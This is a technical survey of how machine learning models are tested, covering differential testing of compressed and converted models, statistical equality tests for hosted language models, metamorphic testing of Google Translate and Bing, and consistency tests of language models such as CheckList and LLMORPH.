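DFLARE stacks edits on an image without limiting the total change, so enough blur and noise could make the image invalid. On 19 of the 21 pairs, though, it needed no more than about 35 tries on average. The copy still behaves differently from its original on an invalid image, but this affects users only if such images turn up in practice.

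A success rate of 100% on every pair also can't show which copy is closest to the original, but the effort of the search can. Tian, Zhang and colleagues made 13 copies of one classifier, each with a different layer pruned. Their accuracies ranged from 86.24% to 86.37%, against 86.34% for the original, so accuracy gave a developer no reason to prefer one copy over another. Yet disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the output than when it was near the input. The researchers recommend the copies whose disagreements took the most effort to find. A developer with plenty of unlabelled images from real use could also count how often each copy disagrees with the original on those images.

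The researchers tried to repair the copies by training a small network to correct their outputs. On average, the network removed 33% of the disagreements it was tested on, but it created new ones on 4% of the images where the two versions had agreed. When the researchers ran DFLARE again on six of the repaired copies, it still found a disagreement for every starting image, though it needed more tries.

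DFLARE also works on speech recognition after some adaptation. From one altered recording, the original model transcribed "assumed" and its quantized copy "summed".

### Faults in conversion

Converting a model can go wrong for reasons unrelated to precision. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment in which the same group converted three image classifiers between four frameworks. Of the 36 conversions, 11 failed outright, 15 produced a model that labeled some images differently (in the worst case, all of them), and only 10 matched the original on every image.

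Some conversion faults have simple causes. A classifier expects pixel values on a certain scale, and frameworks prepare images differently. At least five of the 15 faulty conversions could be fixed just by using the original preparation step instead of the new framework's official one. In another test, the researchers set the wrong image size when converting a classifier. The converter finished without a warning, and 37% of the predicted labels changed.

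A subtler fault is mixing up the order of a tensor's dimensions. Some frameworks store an image as height × width × colour, and others as colour × height × width. A converter that moves the colour dimension to the front may also swap height and width, which flips the image across its diagonal. If the image is 224 pixels high and 224 wide, the result still has the right shape, so a shape check can't catch the fault. Such faults changed up to 68% of labels.

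FetaFix compares the original and converted models part by part, copies settings or weights from the original into the converted one, and keeps each change that reduces the disagreement. It fully repaired 12 of the 15 faulty conversions and brought two more below 1.5% disagreement. Louloudakis and colleagues report that it fixed 462 of 755 faults, but 430 of those were differences in individual sets of weights. Many of these had a common cause, so it is more meaningful to count the 15 faulty conversions.

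Precision and conversion faults can also overlap. In four of those conversions, the converter changed the weights by amounts the researchers call negligible, but 3% to 10% of the labels changed.

In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) studied 200 resolved problem reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters to ONNX. A third of the reports concerned models that ran but behaved wrongly. The true share of such faults is probably higher, since many users never notice them. The researchers also surveyed engineers, and only 5 of the 16 who explained how they deal with ONNX problems mentioned testing the converted model.

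After conversion, many developers run the ONNX Optimizer, which simplifies a network by merging or deleting operations. The optimizer does not reduce numerical precision, so the outputs should stay the same. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) checked this on 130 public models with a tool called DiTOX (OODTE in an earlier version of the paper). DiTOX runs each model before and after optimization. If the results differ, it applies the optimizer's 47 steps one at a time to find the step responsible.

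With the default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an unusable model in 12 cases and changed the outputs in 34. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them new. Twelve of the 15 caused crashes, two changed outputs and one produced a warning. But five of the crash bugs are in two steps whose documentation already warns that they don't fully follow the ONNX standard.

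One of the two output bugs silently upgraded the file to a newer version of the format, which changed the results of many older models. The other is in a step that should fold one operation into the weights of the operation before it, but in some models replaced both with a chain of separate operations.

None of the changes affected any classifier's top label, but in the worst case the ranking of the ten most likely labels changed for 13% of images. An app that shows only the top label would not be affected, but one that offers a list of suggestions might be. The optimized YOLOv3 object detector found almost exactly the same objects as the original, but its bounding boxes were in slightly different places. On average, the overlap between the old and new boxes was only 85% of the total area they covered. That could matter to a system that uses the boxes to locate pedestrians.

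### Comparing copies of a language model

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently twice. One mismatch between an original and its copy therefore doesn't show that the two behave differently, and the tester has to compare many answers from each. These comparisons matter most to people who use a model through a hosting company, since they can't see what the company has done to it.

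Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the hosted one. Long answers almost never match exactly, so the researchers count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If k is that count, P the reference and Q the hosted copy, the distance between them is

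$$\mathbb{E}[k(P,P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P,Q)]$$

where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose that two answers from the same source match at 6 positions on average, but an answer from P and one from Q match at only 5. The distance is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. If the sources were identical, the cross-matches would also average 6 and the distance would be 0.

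Chance alone makes the measured distance differ from zero. To allow for this, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, then repeatedly split them at random and recompute the distance. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the test reports a difference. It will wrongly report a difference between identical sources about one time in twenty.

Gao and colleagues tried this on copies they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. The test's median detection rate for quantized and watermarked copies was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, so a pass does not prove that two copies are identical. It was sensitive to retraining, and could detect just 42 training steps on computer code by comparing continuations of Wikipedia passages.

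In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 of them as different from the weights Meta released. If all 31 had matched Meta's weights, the test would have flagged one or two by mistake, so most of the 11 probably did differ. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. The test can't show why a copy differs or whether its answers are worse. A company might have quantized the model, added a watermark or set up the sampling wrongly.

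Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has built a check for copies of its Kimi K2 model that other companies host. According to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the check replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model can call tools, such as a search function. It then compares the hosted copy with Moonshot's own service on when each calls a tool and what instructions it gives the tool.

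vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of a popular program for running language models, gives results from this check. Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful tool calls in 4,000 conversations, with no badly formed ones. Its faster "Turbo" service made 1,301. That gap of 15 is a useful baseline, because it shows how much two official versions can differ. The engineer's first attempt to run the published weights in vLLM gave results so far from Moonshot's that the post calls them "broken". Hosting software can therefore spoil a model that nobody has compressed, much as the compiler fault in Claude did.

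Short tests can miss small faults. Suppose a faulty copy picks a different token from the original once in every thousand. Over 50 tokens, the chance of at least one change is about 5%, but over 10,000 tokens it is almost certain. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* therefore includes a mathematics exam with long answers in its wider set of checks, to catch damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, also plans to publish each hosting company's results.

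### Which differences matter?

When a copy and the original give different answers, the copy's may be better. One of the classifiers that Tian, Zhang and colleagues pruned rose from 87.48% to 88.44% accuracy, so on at least 96 of every 10,000 images the pruned copy was right where the original was wrong. In other cases neither model has much basis for its choice, as when the original prefers "cat" to "dog" by 50.5% to 49.5% and the copy reverses the two. Many of the disagreements on ordinary images are probably like this, because rounding usually moves the scores only slightly.

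A tester can sort these cases by labelling only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. If the earlier networks, with 92% and 91.5% accuracy, disagree on 5% of inputs and one of them is right each time, the copy gets 2.75% of inputs wrong that the original got right, and 2.25% right that the original got wrong. The accuracy figures show only the half-point difference. Someone who has built a product around the original will probably care most about the 2.75%, especially where the original was confident. Those errors are the least likely to be due to chance and the most likely to reveal a fault that a developer can fix.

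If a compressed or converted language model words an answer differently from the original, the change is usually harmless, but one badly formed tool call can stop the program that depends on it. Refusal of dangerous requests needs a separate test. A copy could continue Wikipedia passages just as the original does and still refuse less often, and a general comparison would not reveal this.

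## How can a translation be checked without a reference translation?

A newly written sentence has no reference translation, but testers can run a translator on two related inputs and check whether the translations are consistent with each other. From 2019 on, researchers tried several checks of this kind on Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing translator, and found hundreds of errors in translations of ordinary news sentences. When they ran four testing tools on the same 200 sentences, 54% to 79% of the reported errors were real, depending on the tool and the translator.

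### Why a score is not enough

The usual automatic score for a translation, BLEU, compares it with a reference, which is a translation written by a person. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, give it as

$$BLEU = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Here p_n is the fraction of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short translations. It equals e^(1−r/c) when the translation has c words and the reference has r words, with r > c.

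*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a father who used Google Translate to read a German notice from Zurich Zoo. The English version promised free entry to children up to 15 who showed ID but left out "on their birthday", and the zoo refused to let his son in free. Google's sentence had 20 words and the correct one 23. All of Google's single words and word pairs occur in the correct version, as do 17 of its 18 three-word sequences and 15 of its 17 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies the average of these proportions by a brevity penalty, here 0.86, which gives a score of 0.82 out of 1.

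A correct but freely worded translation might be "Kids aged 15 or under get into the zoo free on their birthday if they show valid ID". No run of four words in it occurs in the reference, so its BLEU score is 0. Such cases matter less when BLEU is computed over a large collection of text, but BLEU is a poor check on a single sentence. It also needs a reference for every sentence, which someone has to write by hand.

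### Swapping one word

SIT, a tool by He and colleagues, assumes that two sentences differing in one word should get translations with the same structure. Google Translate gave matching Chinese translations for "I live on campus with smart people" and the same sentence with "cute" instead of "smart". With "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

SIT hides one noun or adjective at a time and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to suggest other words for the same place. It translates every version and runs a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar, on each translation. The parser links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link, for example as a subject or a modifier. If n_r(T) is the number of links of type r in translation T, the distance between two translations is

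$$D(T,T') = \sum_r |n_r(T)-n_r(T')|$$

Suppose one translation has three modifier links and one subject link, and the other has one modifier link and two subject links. The distance between them is |3 − 1| + |1 − 2| = 3. The formula ignores where the links are, so moving "on Friday" from the start of a sentence to the end does not change the distance.

The researchers took 200 English sentences from CNN's politics and business pages and translated them into Chinese. SIT reported a sentence when the distance to its most different variant exceeded a threshold. People found an error in 64 of 92 reports for Google Translate (69.5%) and 70 of 100 for Bing.

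A report counted as real if either translation contained any error. Within the reported pairs, the researchers found 55 errors in Google's translations of the original sentences and 60 in Bing's, so many reports would have counted as real regardless of the swap's effect. Still, the distance seems to help identify real reports, because raising the threshold from 4 to 15 raised their share for Bing to about 86%.

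### Comparing the words that did not change

TransRepair, a tool by Sun and colleagues, compares the wording of translations instead of their grammar. In July 2019, Google Translate turned "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese that meant men do very good research. When "Men" was replaced with "Women", the Chinese meant that women do a lot of research.

TransRepair swaps a noun, adjective or number for another that two models of word meaning both rate as very similar. It discards the new sentence if the replacement is a different part of speech from the original. Sun and colleagues checked 400 of the resulting sentence pairs and rejected only three, one of which had turned "a kind spirit" into "a sort spirit".

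The two translations should match except for the changed word, but the tool can't be sure which Chinese characters stand for that word. It therefore finds the stretches where the translations differ, tries deleting one from each, and keeps the highest similarity it gets. One of its four similarity measures is

$$M = \frac{\mathrm{len}(LCS(t_1,t_2))}{\max(\mathrm{len}(t_1),\mathrm{len}(t_2))}$$

where LCS is the longest series of characters that occurs in both translations in the same order. In the research example, deleting the characters for "men" and "women" leaves 15 and 14 characters, and 13 of them match, so M is 13/15, or 0.87. The tool reports any pair below 0.963, a limit the researchers chose with the help of 100 hand-labelled translations.

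Sun and colleagues tested Google Translate and a research model, starting from 2,001 news sentences. They read 298 pairs of translations from each and judged 107 of Google's pairs (36%) and 140 of the research model's (47%) inconsistent. Depending on the measure, 77% to 81% of the tool's alarms for Google were correct, as were 88% to 91% of those for the research model. The tool missed between 8% and 19% of the inconsistencies.

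These figures count inconsistencies, which are not always errors. The researchers marked a pair as inconsistent if, apart from the changed word, the translations differed in meaning, in tone or in the spelling of a name. They also repaired inconsistent translations automatically by adopting the wording that agreed best with the translations of similar sentences. On Google's output, the repair made 33 of 39 pairs more consistent. But of the 78 translations in the 39 pairs, 22 improved, 8 got worse and 48 stayed about as good. Many inconsistent pairs therefore probably contained two translations of similar quality.

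### Different meanings, same translation

During the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, the Norwegian team's cooks tried to order 1,500 eggs with the help of Google Translate and received 15,000. If a translator gives the same Korean for "1,500 eggs" and "15,000 eggs", even a tester who knows no Korean can tell that at least one translation is wrong, because sentences with different meanings must not get the same translation. Gupta, He and colleagues built this relation into a tool called PatInv, described in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*.

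PatInv either replaces a word with one suggested by BERT or deletes a word or phrase. It uses thesauruses to filter out synonyms of the original word. In one pair, "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing" became "The South has died as a hub", and the Chinese translation did not change. PatInv reports a pair only when the two translations are identical, so it needs no similarity threshold.

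Gupta and colleagues translated the same 200 CNN sentences into Chinese and Hindi. The word-replacement method reported 799 suspected errors, of which 452 (56.6%) were real. It was least accurate on Bing's Hindi translations, where 3 of 27 reports were real errors. Together, the two methods found 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing. Most had omitted or mistranslated words, which is expected because if a translator skips a word, its output won't reflect a change to that word.

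### A phrase alone and in context

He, Meister and Su (2020), in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, keep a noun phrase unchanged and vary the text around it, since its translation should stay much the same. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly, but its Chinese translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie.

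Their tool, Purity, uses a parser to pick noun phrases out of real sentences, so it never has to invent text. It then counts the words in the translation of the phrase that are missing from the translation of the longer text:

$$dist = |BoW_r \setminus BoW_{con}|$$

A bag of words (BoW) lists the words in a text, including repeats, but ignores their order. The distance is the number of words in the phrase's translation that are missing from the longer text's translation. If the phrase became "two interesting books" and the longer text became "we watch two movies and two basketball games", the distance would be 2, because "interesting" and "books" are missing. For Chinese, Purity counts characters instead of words. The measure can't detect extra words in the longer translation, or the right words in a misleading order.

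With a threshold of zero, Purity made 194 reports for Google Translate and 226 for Bing on the CNN sentences. People confirmed 79.3% of the Google reports and 78.3% of the Bing reports. Because several reports can concern the same translation, there were fewer distinct wrong translations, 123 for Google and 142 for Bing.

### The four tools on the same sentences

Two groups with some members in common developed Purity and PatInv, and they also reran SIT and TransRepair on the CNN sentences. The table shows how many of the reported English-to-Chinese errors were real.

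| Tool | Google Translate | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| SIT | 67 of 103 (65%) | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| TransRepair | 67 of 106 (63%) | 46 of 74 (62%) |
| PatInv, replacing words | 182 of 303 (60%) | 183 of 338 (54%) |
| Purity | 154 of 194 (79%) | 177 of 226 (78%) |

Purity did best, but its own designers judged the reports. They also had to rewrite TransRepair from its description and allowed looser word swaps than Sun and colleagues did, which may have produced more bad pairs. Their standard was also stricter, because a report counted as correct only if there was an actual translation error. That may be much of the reason TransRepair's share of correct reports for Google is lower here than the 77% to 81% in its designers' own test.

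The tools mostly found different errors. Purity, SIT and TransRepair all caught the same 14 wrong translations, but Purity caught 207 that the other two missed, SIT 155 and TransRepair 88. SIT and TransRepair together found only 36 of the 431 wrong Chinese translations that PatInv found. A tester therefore finds more errors by adding another relation than by choosing the best one.

He and colleagues sorted the translation errors that SIT found into five kinds, and used the same kinds for Purity. This table gives the number of translations with each kind of error, and one translation can contain several kinds.

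| Kind of error | Example | SIT: Google, Bing | Purity: Google, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | "lying to Congress" became "lying" | 35, 17 | 29, 19 |
| Something added or repeated | "was an honor" appeared twice | 9, 8 | 15, 7 |
| Wrong word or phrase | "the General Motors plant" became "the General Motors company" | 44, 54 | 72, 89 |
| Modifier attached to the wrong word | "prisoners of privilege" became "prisoners' privilege" | 4, 2 | 13, 10 |
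| Right words, wrong logic | "approval on two separate occasions" became "approve two separate occasions" | 27, 31 | 23, 55 |

The error with "prisoners of privilege" appeared only after a swap. The original sentence had "bastions of privilege", which Google Translate handled correctly.

*Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*, by Ji, Feng and Liu, uses a relation close to SIT's, that a sentence and a longer one derived from it should have translations with similar structures. From 600 sentences, the method found 2,212 errors in Bing, 1,910 in Google Translate and 1,590 in Youdao, a Chinese service, and about 77% of its reports were right. The researchers reported the errors to the companies, and by the time they submitted their paper, 32.0% of those reported to Bing, 15.4% of those reported to Google and 14.3% of those reported to Youdao had disappeared. Some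 may have disappeared through routine updates, so these figures are weak evidence that developers acted on the reports.

### Where the false alarms come from

Cho and colleagues collected false alarm rates from eight studies of translation testing. The rates range from 0% to 57%, but both extremes are based on few reports. The 57% comes from PatInv's deletion method on political news, where 8 of 14 reports for Google's Chinese translations were false. The 0% comes from Purity at stricter thresholds, where it produced between 3 and 21 reports at a time.

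Parser errors caused 6 of Purity's 89 false alarms. In one case, the parser took "foreign makers thanks" for a noun phrase, although "thanks" belonged to "thanks to lower manufacturing costs". The supposed noun phrase then got a different translation on its own than in the sentence.

Other false alarms come from the swapped word. BERT can suggest a word that fits the grammar but makes no sense, as when "on the way" becomes "on the fact", which justifies a different sentence structure in the translation. A sensible swap can also lead to a different but correct construction. For example, "10 years from now" and "after 10 years" mean the same, but a parser gives them different structures.

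Most of Purity's false alarms came from synonyms in the output. For example, Bing translated "parts" in "other parts of the world" with one Chinese word in the phrase and another, equally good one in the longer text. With differences of up to two characters ignored, 115 of 122 reports (94%) were correct, but the number of correct reports fell by about two thirds, from 331 to 115.

PatInv can raise an unusual kind of false alarm when a translator fills in the deleted word. When the tool removed "months" from "Three months later, Holmes was indicted", the Chinese translation still specified three months, which most readers would call a sensible repair.

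Later methods try to compare meaning more directly. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) matches each group of related words in one translation with its counterpart in the other, then compares the two. This improved by 35.9% a combined measure of accuracy and completeness in locating errors. *SemMT* (2020) checks whether a translation preserves a sentence's meaning and represents logical relations and words such as "all" or "some" as formal patterns.

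*Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) uses some reference translations. A translation system passes only if its translation of the original sentence scores well and its translation of the altered sentence stays close to the first translation. The quality check catches cases where both translations contain the same mistake, which a consistency test alone would miss.

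### When language models translate

General-purpose language models now also translate text, but researchers have been slow to test them with these relations. Cho and colleagues' 2025 catalogue of relations for language tasks includes 24 for translation, but their experiments on language models covered four other tasks. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool from that work, calls metamorphic testing of language models "still unexpectedly underexplored". The error counts for Google and Bing date from about 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence of how well any current system translates.

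The relations should still apply to language models, but the tests would need changes because a model's wording varies from one run to the next. The tester could translate the original several times and report only differences larger than the usual variation. Random wording is a bigger problem for PatInv, which reports an error only when the translations are identical. A model may ignore a changed word and still phrase the rest differently, and PatInv would then miss the error.

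False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reports for a better translator, as they do for a better image classifier, because real errors would become rarer while synonyms would still set off false alarms. Language models could help by judging the translations. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2025) had ChatGPT mark and classify errors in specialised texts translated by DeepL and by ChatGPT itself, then compared its marks with those of human experts. On DeepL's translations, ChatGPT found most of the errors the experts marked, and most of its own marks were right. This method needs neither a reference nor a second sentence. But a model that misinterprets a sentence when translating it could do so again when judging the translation, so using a different model seems safer. A language model could also compare the two translations in a metamorphic pair, and would probably recognise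 two Chinese words for "parts" as synonyms.

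## Do language models answer reworded inputs consistently?

Language models sometimes change their answers when an input is reworded without changing its meaning. In the largest study, three models from 2023 and 2024 broke the expected relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests, and 62% of the violations that people checked were real errors. Models tested in 2026 nearly always handle simple rewordings but are less reliable when the new wording adds negations. Researchers have only begun to test agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

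### CheckList

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, lists skills that language software needs, such as handling negation and names. It prompts the tester to write up to three kinds of test for each skill: invariance tests, directional tests and minimum functionality tests. A minimum functionality test is a set of short sentences with known answers, all aimed at one skill. For example, a sentiment program should rate "The food is not poor." as positive or neutral. These tests are not metamorphic, because the tester has to supply the right answer.

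The table shows how often the sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed some more of these tests.

| Test | Kind | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Swap one person's name for another | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
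| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a positive phrase such as "You are brilliant." | Directional | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |

Small wobbles did not count. A service failed an invariance test only if its answer changed and its confidence moved by more than 0.1.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether CheckList helps people find bugs. They gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs each that they considered worth fixing. The six who received the list of skills found 5.5, and the six who also received tools for generating sentences from templates found 6.2. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the experiment supports using the list of skills but provides no evidence about metamorphic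 testing.

In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service came up with roughly 30 tests, about half of them invariance or directional tests. The service had already gone through many rounds of bug reports and fixes, but the team still found many bugs it had not known about.

### Relations for many tasks

A large language model does whatever task its instructions describe, so testers want relations that work for more than one task. Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, build them from five templates. The simplest is

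$$M(x, p) = M(P(x), p)$$

where M is the model, x is a text, p is the instruction (such as "classify the sentiment") and P is a change to the text, such as swapping letters. The instruction stays the same. Another template replaces the equals sign with ≠, for changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing words with their antonyms. For summaries and other free text, where two good answers rarely match word for word, a template measures the distance between the outputs.

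The templates cover 13 kinds of change and six tasks, and they generate hundreds of relations. Hyun and colleagues ran them on ChatGPT, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2, and PaLM generally did best. But Cho and colleagues later pointed out that nobody had checked how many of the violations were false alarms.

### The LLMORPH study

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, including the ones for translation. They implemented 36 of these in a tool called LLMORPH and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, a modified version of the open model Mixtral. The models had four tasks:

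- In question answering, the model answers a question from a given passage.
- In natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.
- In sentiment analysis, it rates how positive a text is.
- In relation extraction, it names the relation between two people or things in a text.

The researchers drew 1,000 inputs for each task from existing datasets. Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as adding spaces, and Hermes 2, which was also one of the models under test, wrote the paraphrases. For tasks with free-form answers, another model scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. A score of at least 0.8 counted as the same answer, and a score below 0.4 as a different one.

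*LLMORPH* gives an example from GPT-4o. The passage contains the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque." The question asks which geological features glaciers form, and the prompt tells the model to answer using only the passage, or to answer "unknown" if it can't. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but when LLMORPH added random spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". The second answer is true, but the passage doesn't say that glaciers carve cirques.

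On average, the models violated the metamorphic relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). Rates varied much more between metamorphic relations, from 0% to 80%. The one with the 80% rate swaps the two names in a relation extraction task. A model that says Charles I was the father of Charles II should answer "son" when the names are swapped, but the models usually failed to reverse the relation.

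Cho and colleagues single out two relations as dependable across several tasks. One inserts extra words that should not matter, and the other changes capitalization. The models violated them in 17% and 10% of tests, respectively, and a high share of the violations were real errors.

Two relations for natural language inference were almost useless, with violation rates that round to zero. In the first, if A implies B and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. In the second, if A implies both B and C, then B must not contradict C. Each relation rules out only one of the three possible answers, so a model can give a wrong answer and still pass.

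### Which violations were real errors?

Cho and colleagues randomly drew three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, and three of the researchers judged them. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in some places and 967 in others. The larger number fits the method better, because drawing three violations for each of three models and 108 pairings of task and relation would give 972, and some combinations may have had fewer than three violations.

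Of these violations, 62% were real errors. The sample weighted each combination equally, regardless of how often the models violated the relation, so 62% is not an estimate of the share of real errors among all the violations in the study. *LLMORPH* reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

Bad rewording was the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a deliberate misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The new question is unclear, so a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake. Some other rewordings changed the input too little, although the relation required a different answer.

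Other false alarms came from errors in comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with another wording of the same answer. Natural language inference did not have this problem because the model picks one of three fixed labels, so the tester only has to check whether the labels match.

Ambiguous tasks caused a third group of false alarms. For example, a model may call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and the "successor" in another, and both answers are correct. Cases like this made up 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction.

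A relation can also hold for one task but not another. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, give the example that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the predicted sentiment label. That is reasonable when the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but if the model rates sentiment on a fine numerical scale, the score should probably rise.

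False alarms matter less when a tester only wants to know whether an update has made a system worse. Terragni suggests choosing five to ten relations that suit the system, running them whenever the model or its instructions change, and tracking the violation rate. Suppose a system violates its relations in 18 of 100 tests, and 7 of those violations are false alarms. If it violates them in 25 of the same tests after an update, the 7 false alarms probably explain little of the increase.

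### Chance or rewording?

Language models pick words partly at random, so an answer can change without any rewording. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs on the same input will disagree in

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

or 18% of cases. This happens to equal the average violation rate in the study, so the rate alone doesn't show that rewording had any effect.

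Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating tests nine more times. 62% violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% in all ten. If every test had the same 18% chance of failing on each run, almost none would have failed all ten. Much of the inconsistency is therefore systematic, although the other 38% of tests failed in half of the runs or fewer.

Keeping only the violations that recur does not remove all false alarms. Real errors recurred in all ten runs 21% of the time, while false alarms due to bad rewording did so 46% of the time, because the reworded question is just as flawed on every run. Repetition works better against false alarms caused by bad comparisons of outputs. For example, none of the false alarms over "unknown" answers recurred in all ten runs.

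### Comparison with labelled answers

The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check the answer to each original input. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures average several breakdowns of the tests, so they add up to 101%, and the two violation figures add up to slightly more than 18%.)

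The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests. The relation held in 27% and was violated in the other 10%, so the metamorphic test missed about 73% of the wrong answers. A violation is also only a modest sign that the original answer is wrong. That answer was wrong in 48% of cases with a violation (10 of 21) and 34% of cases without one (27 of 80).

In the 11% of tests where only the relation failed, the original answer was right, so either the answer to the altered input was wrong or the test itself was faulty. Cho and colleagues count these as failures that labelled data would miss. Given the results of the human check, some are surely false alarms, but the rest are real errors on unlabelled inputs.

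The share of wrong answers that went undetected varies by task. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published, rounded figures.

| Task | Tests with a violation | Original answer wrong | Wrong answers with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | 24% | 88% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 29% | 79% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | 18% | 72% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | 87% | 66% |

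The 87% error rate for relation extraction is hard to believe. The researchers compared each answer with one relation from the dataset, even when several were correct, so a model could lose a point for writing "successor" instead of "son". The overall share of wrong answers is therefore probably below 37%, and the 73% is a rough figure.

### Code models

Testers can avoid most bad rewording by testing models on computer code. Renaming a variable throughout a program, for example from "test_counter" to "Bq41wD71", does not change what the program does, provided that the new name is not already in use. A model that looks for bugs should therefore give the same answer for both versions.

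Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers from 2019 to September 2024 and found 121 different ways to change code without changing what it does. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the studies, and dead code, meaning code that never runs, appeared in 64.5%. A tester can put almost anything inside a block that begins "if(false)", including lines copied from a program with a different label. Such lines might make a safe program look faulty to a model that relies on superficial features. Changes to the order of execution, such as replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, appeared in 58%.

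Renaming a variable from "test_counter" to "Bq41wD71" preserves the program's behaviour but removes a clue to what the variable is for. If a model has to describe the program in words, a vaguer description of the renamed version may be reasonable. Few programmers would choose a name like "Bq41wD71", so a failure may matter little in ordinary use. Asgari and colleagues recommend measuring how natural and readable the altered programs are, and how many still compile.

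Some tools also search for the changes that lower a model's score the most. One does this with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and varies the most damaging sets of changes. Its failure rate would describe a worst case, like that of an adversarial attack.

Comparing outputs is also easier when the model writes code. Terragni notes that code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails them. Two differently written programs can therefore count as equivalent if they pass the same tests, so no similarity score is needed.

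### Newer models

Simple rewording causes language models much less trouble than it used to. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues asked two research models whether pairs such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" were the same question. The models got these pairs wrong 65.8% and 98.6% of the time. In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested newer models on a different task in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, and rewordings such as the passive voice rarely caused trouble.

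Gu and Chen wrote 350 short logic questions and four new versions of each, then checked whether the models answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined" correctly. Some versions used a double negation, such as asking whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. Others replaced a rule with its contrapositive, turning "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last three columns of the table show how often a model got both the original and the new version right.

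| Model | Original right | All five versions right | Passive voice | Double negation | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

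Some of the gap between the first two columns follows from arithmetic. A model that got each version right 98% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right for only about 90% of the questions (0.98⁵). GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is far below that, so negation was a real weakness for it.

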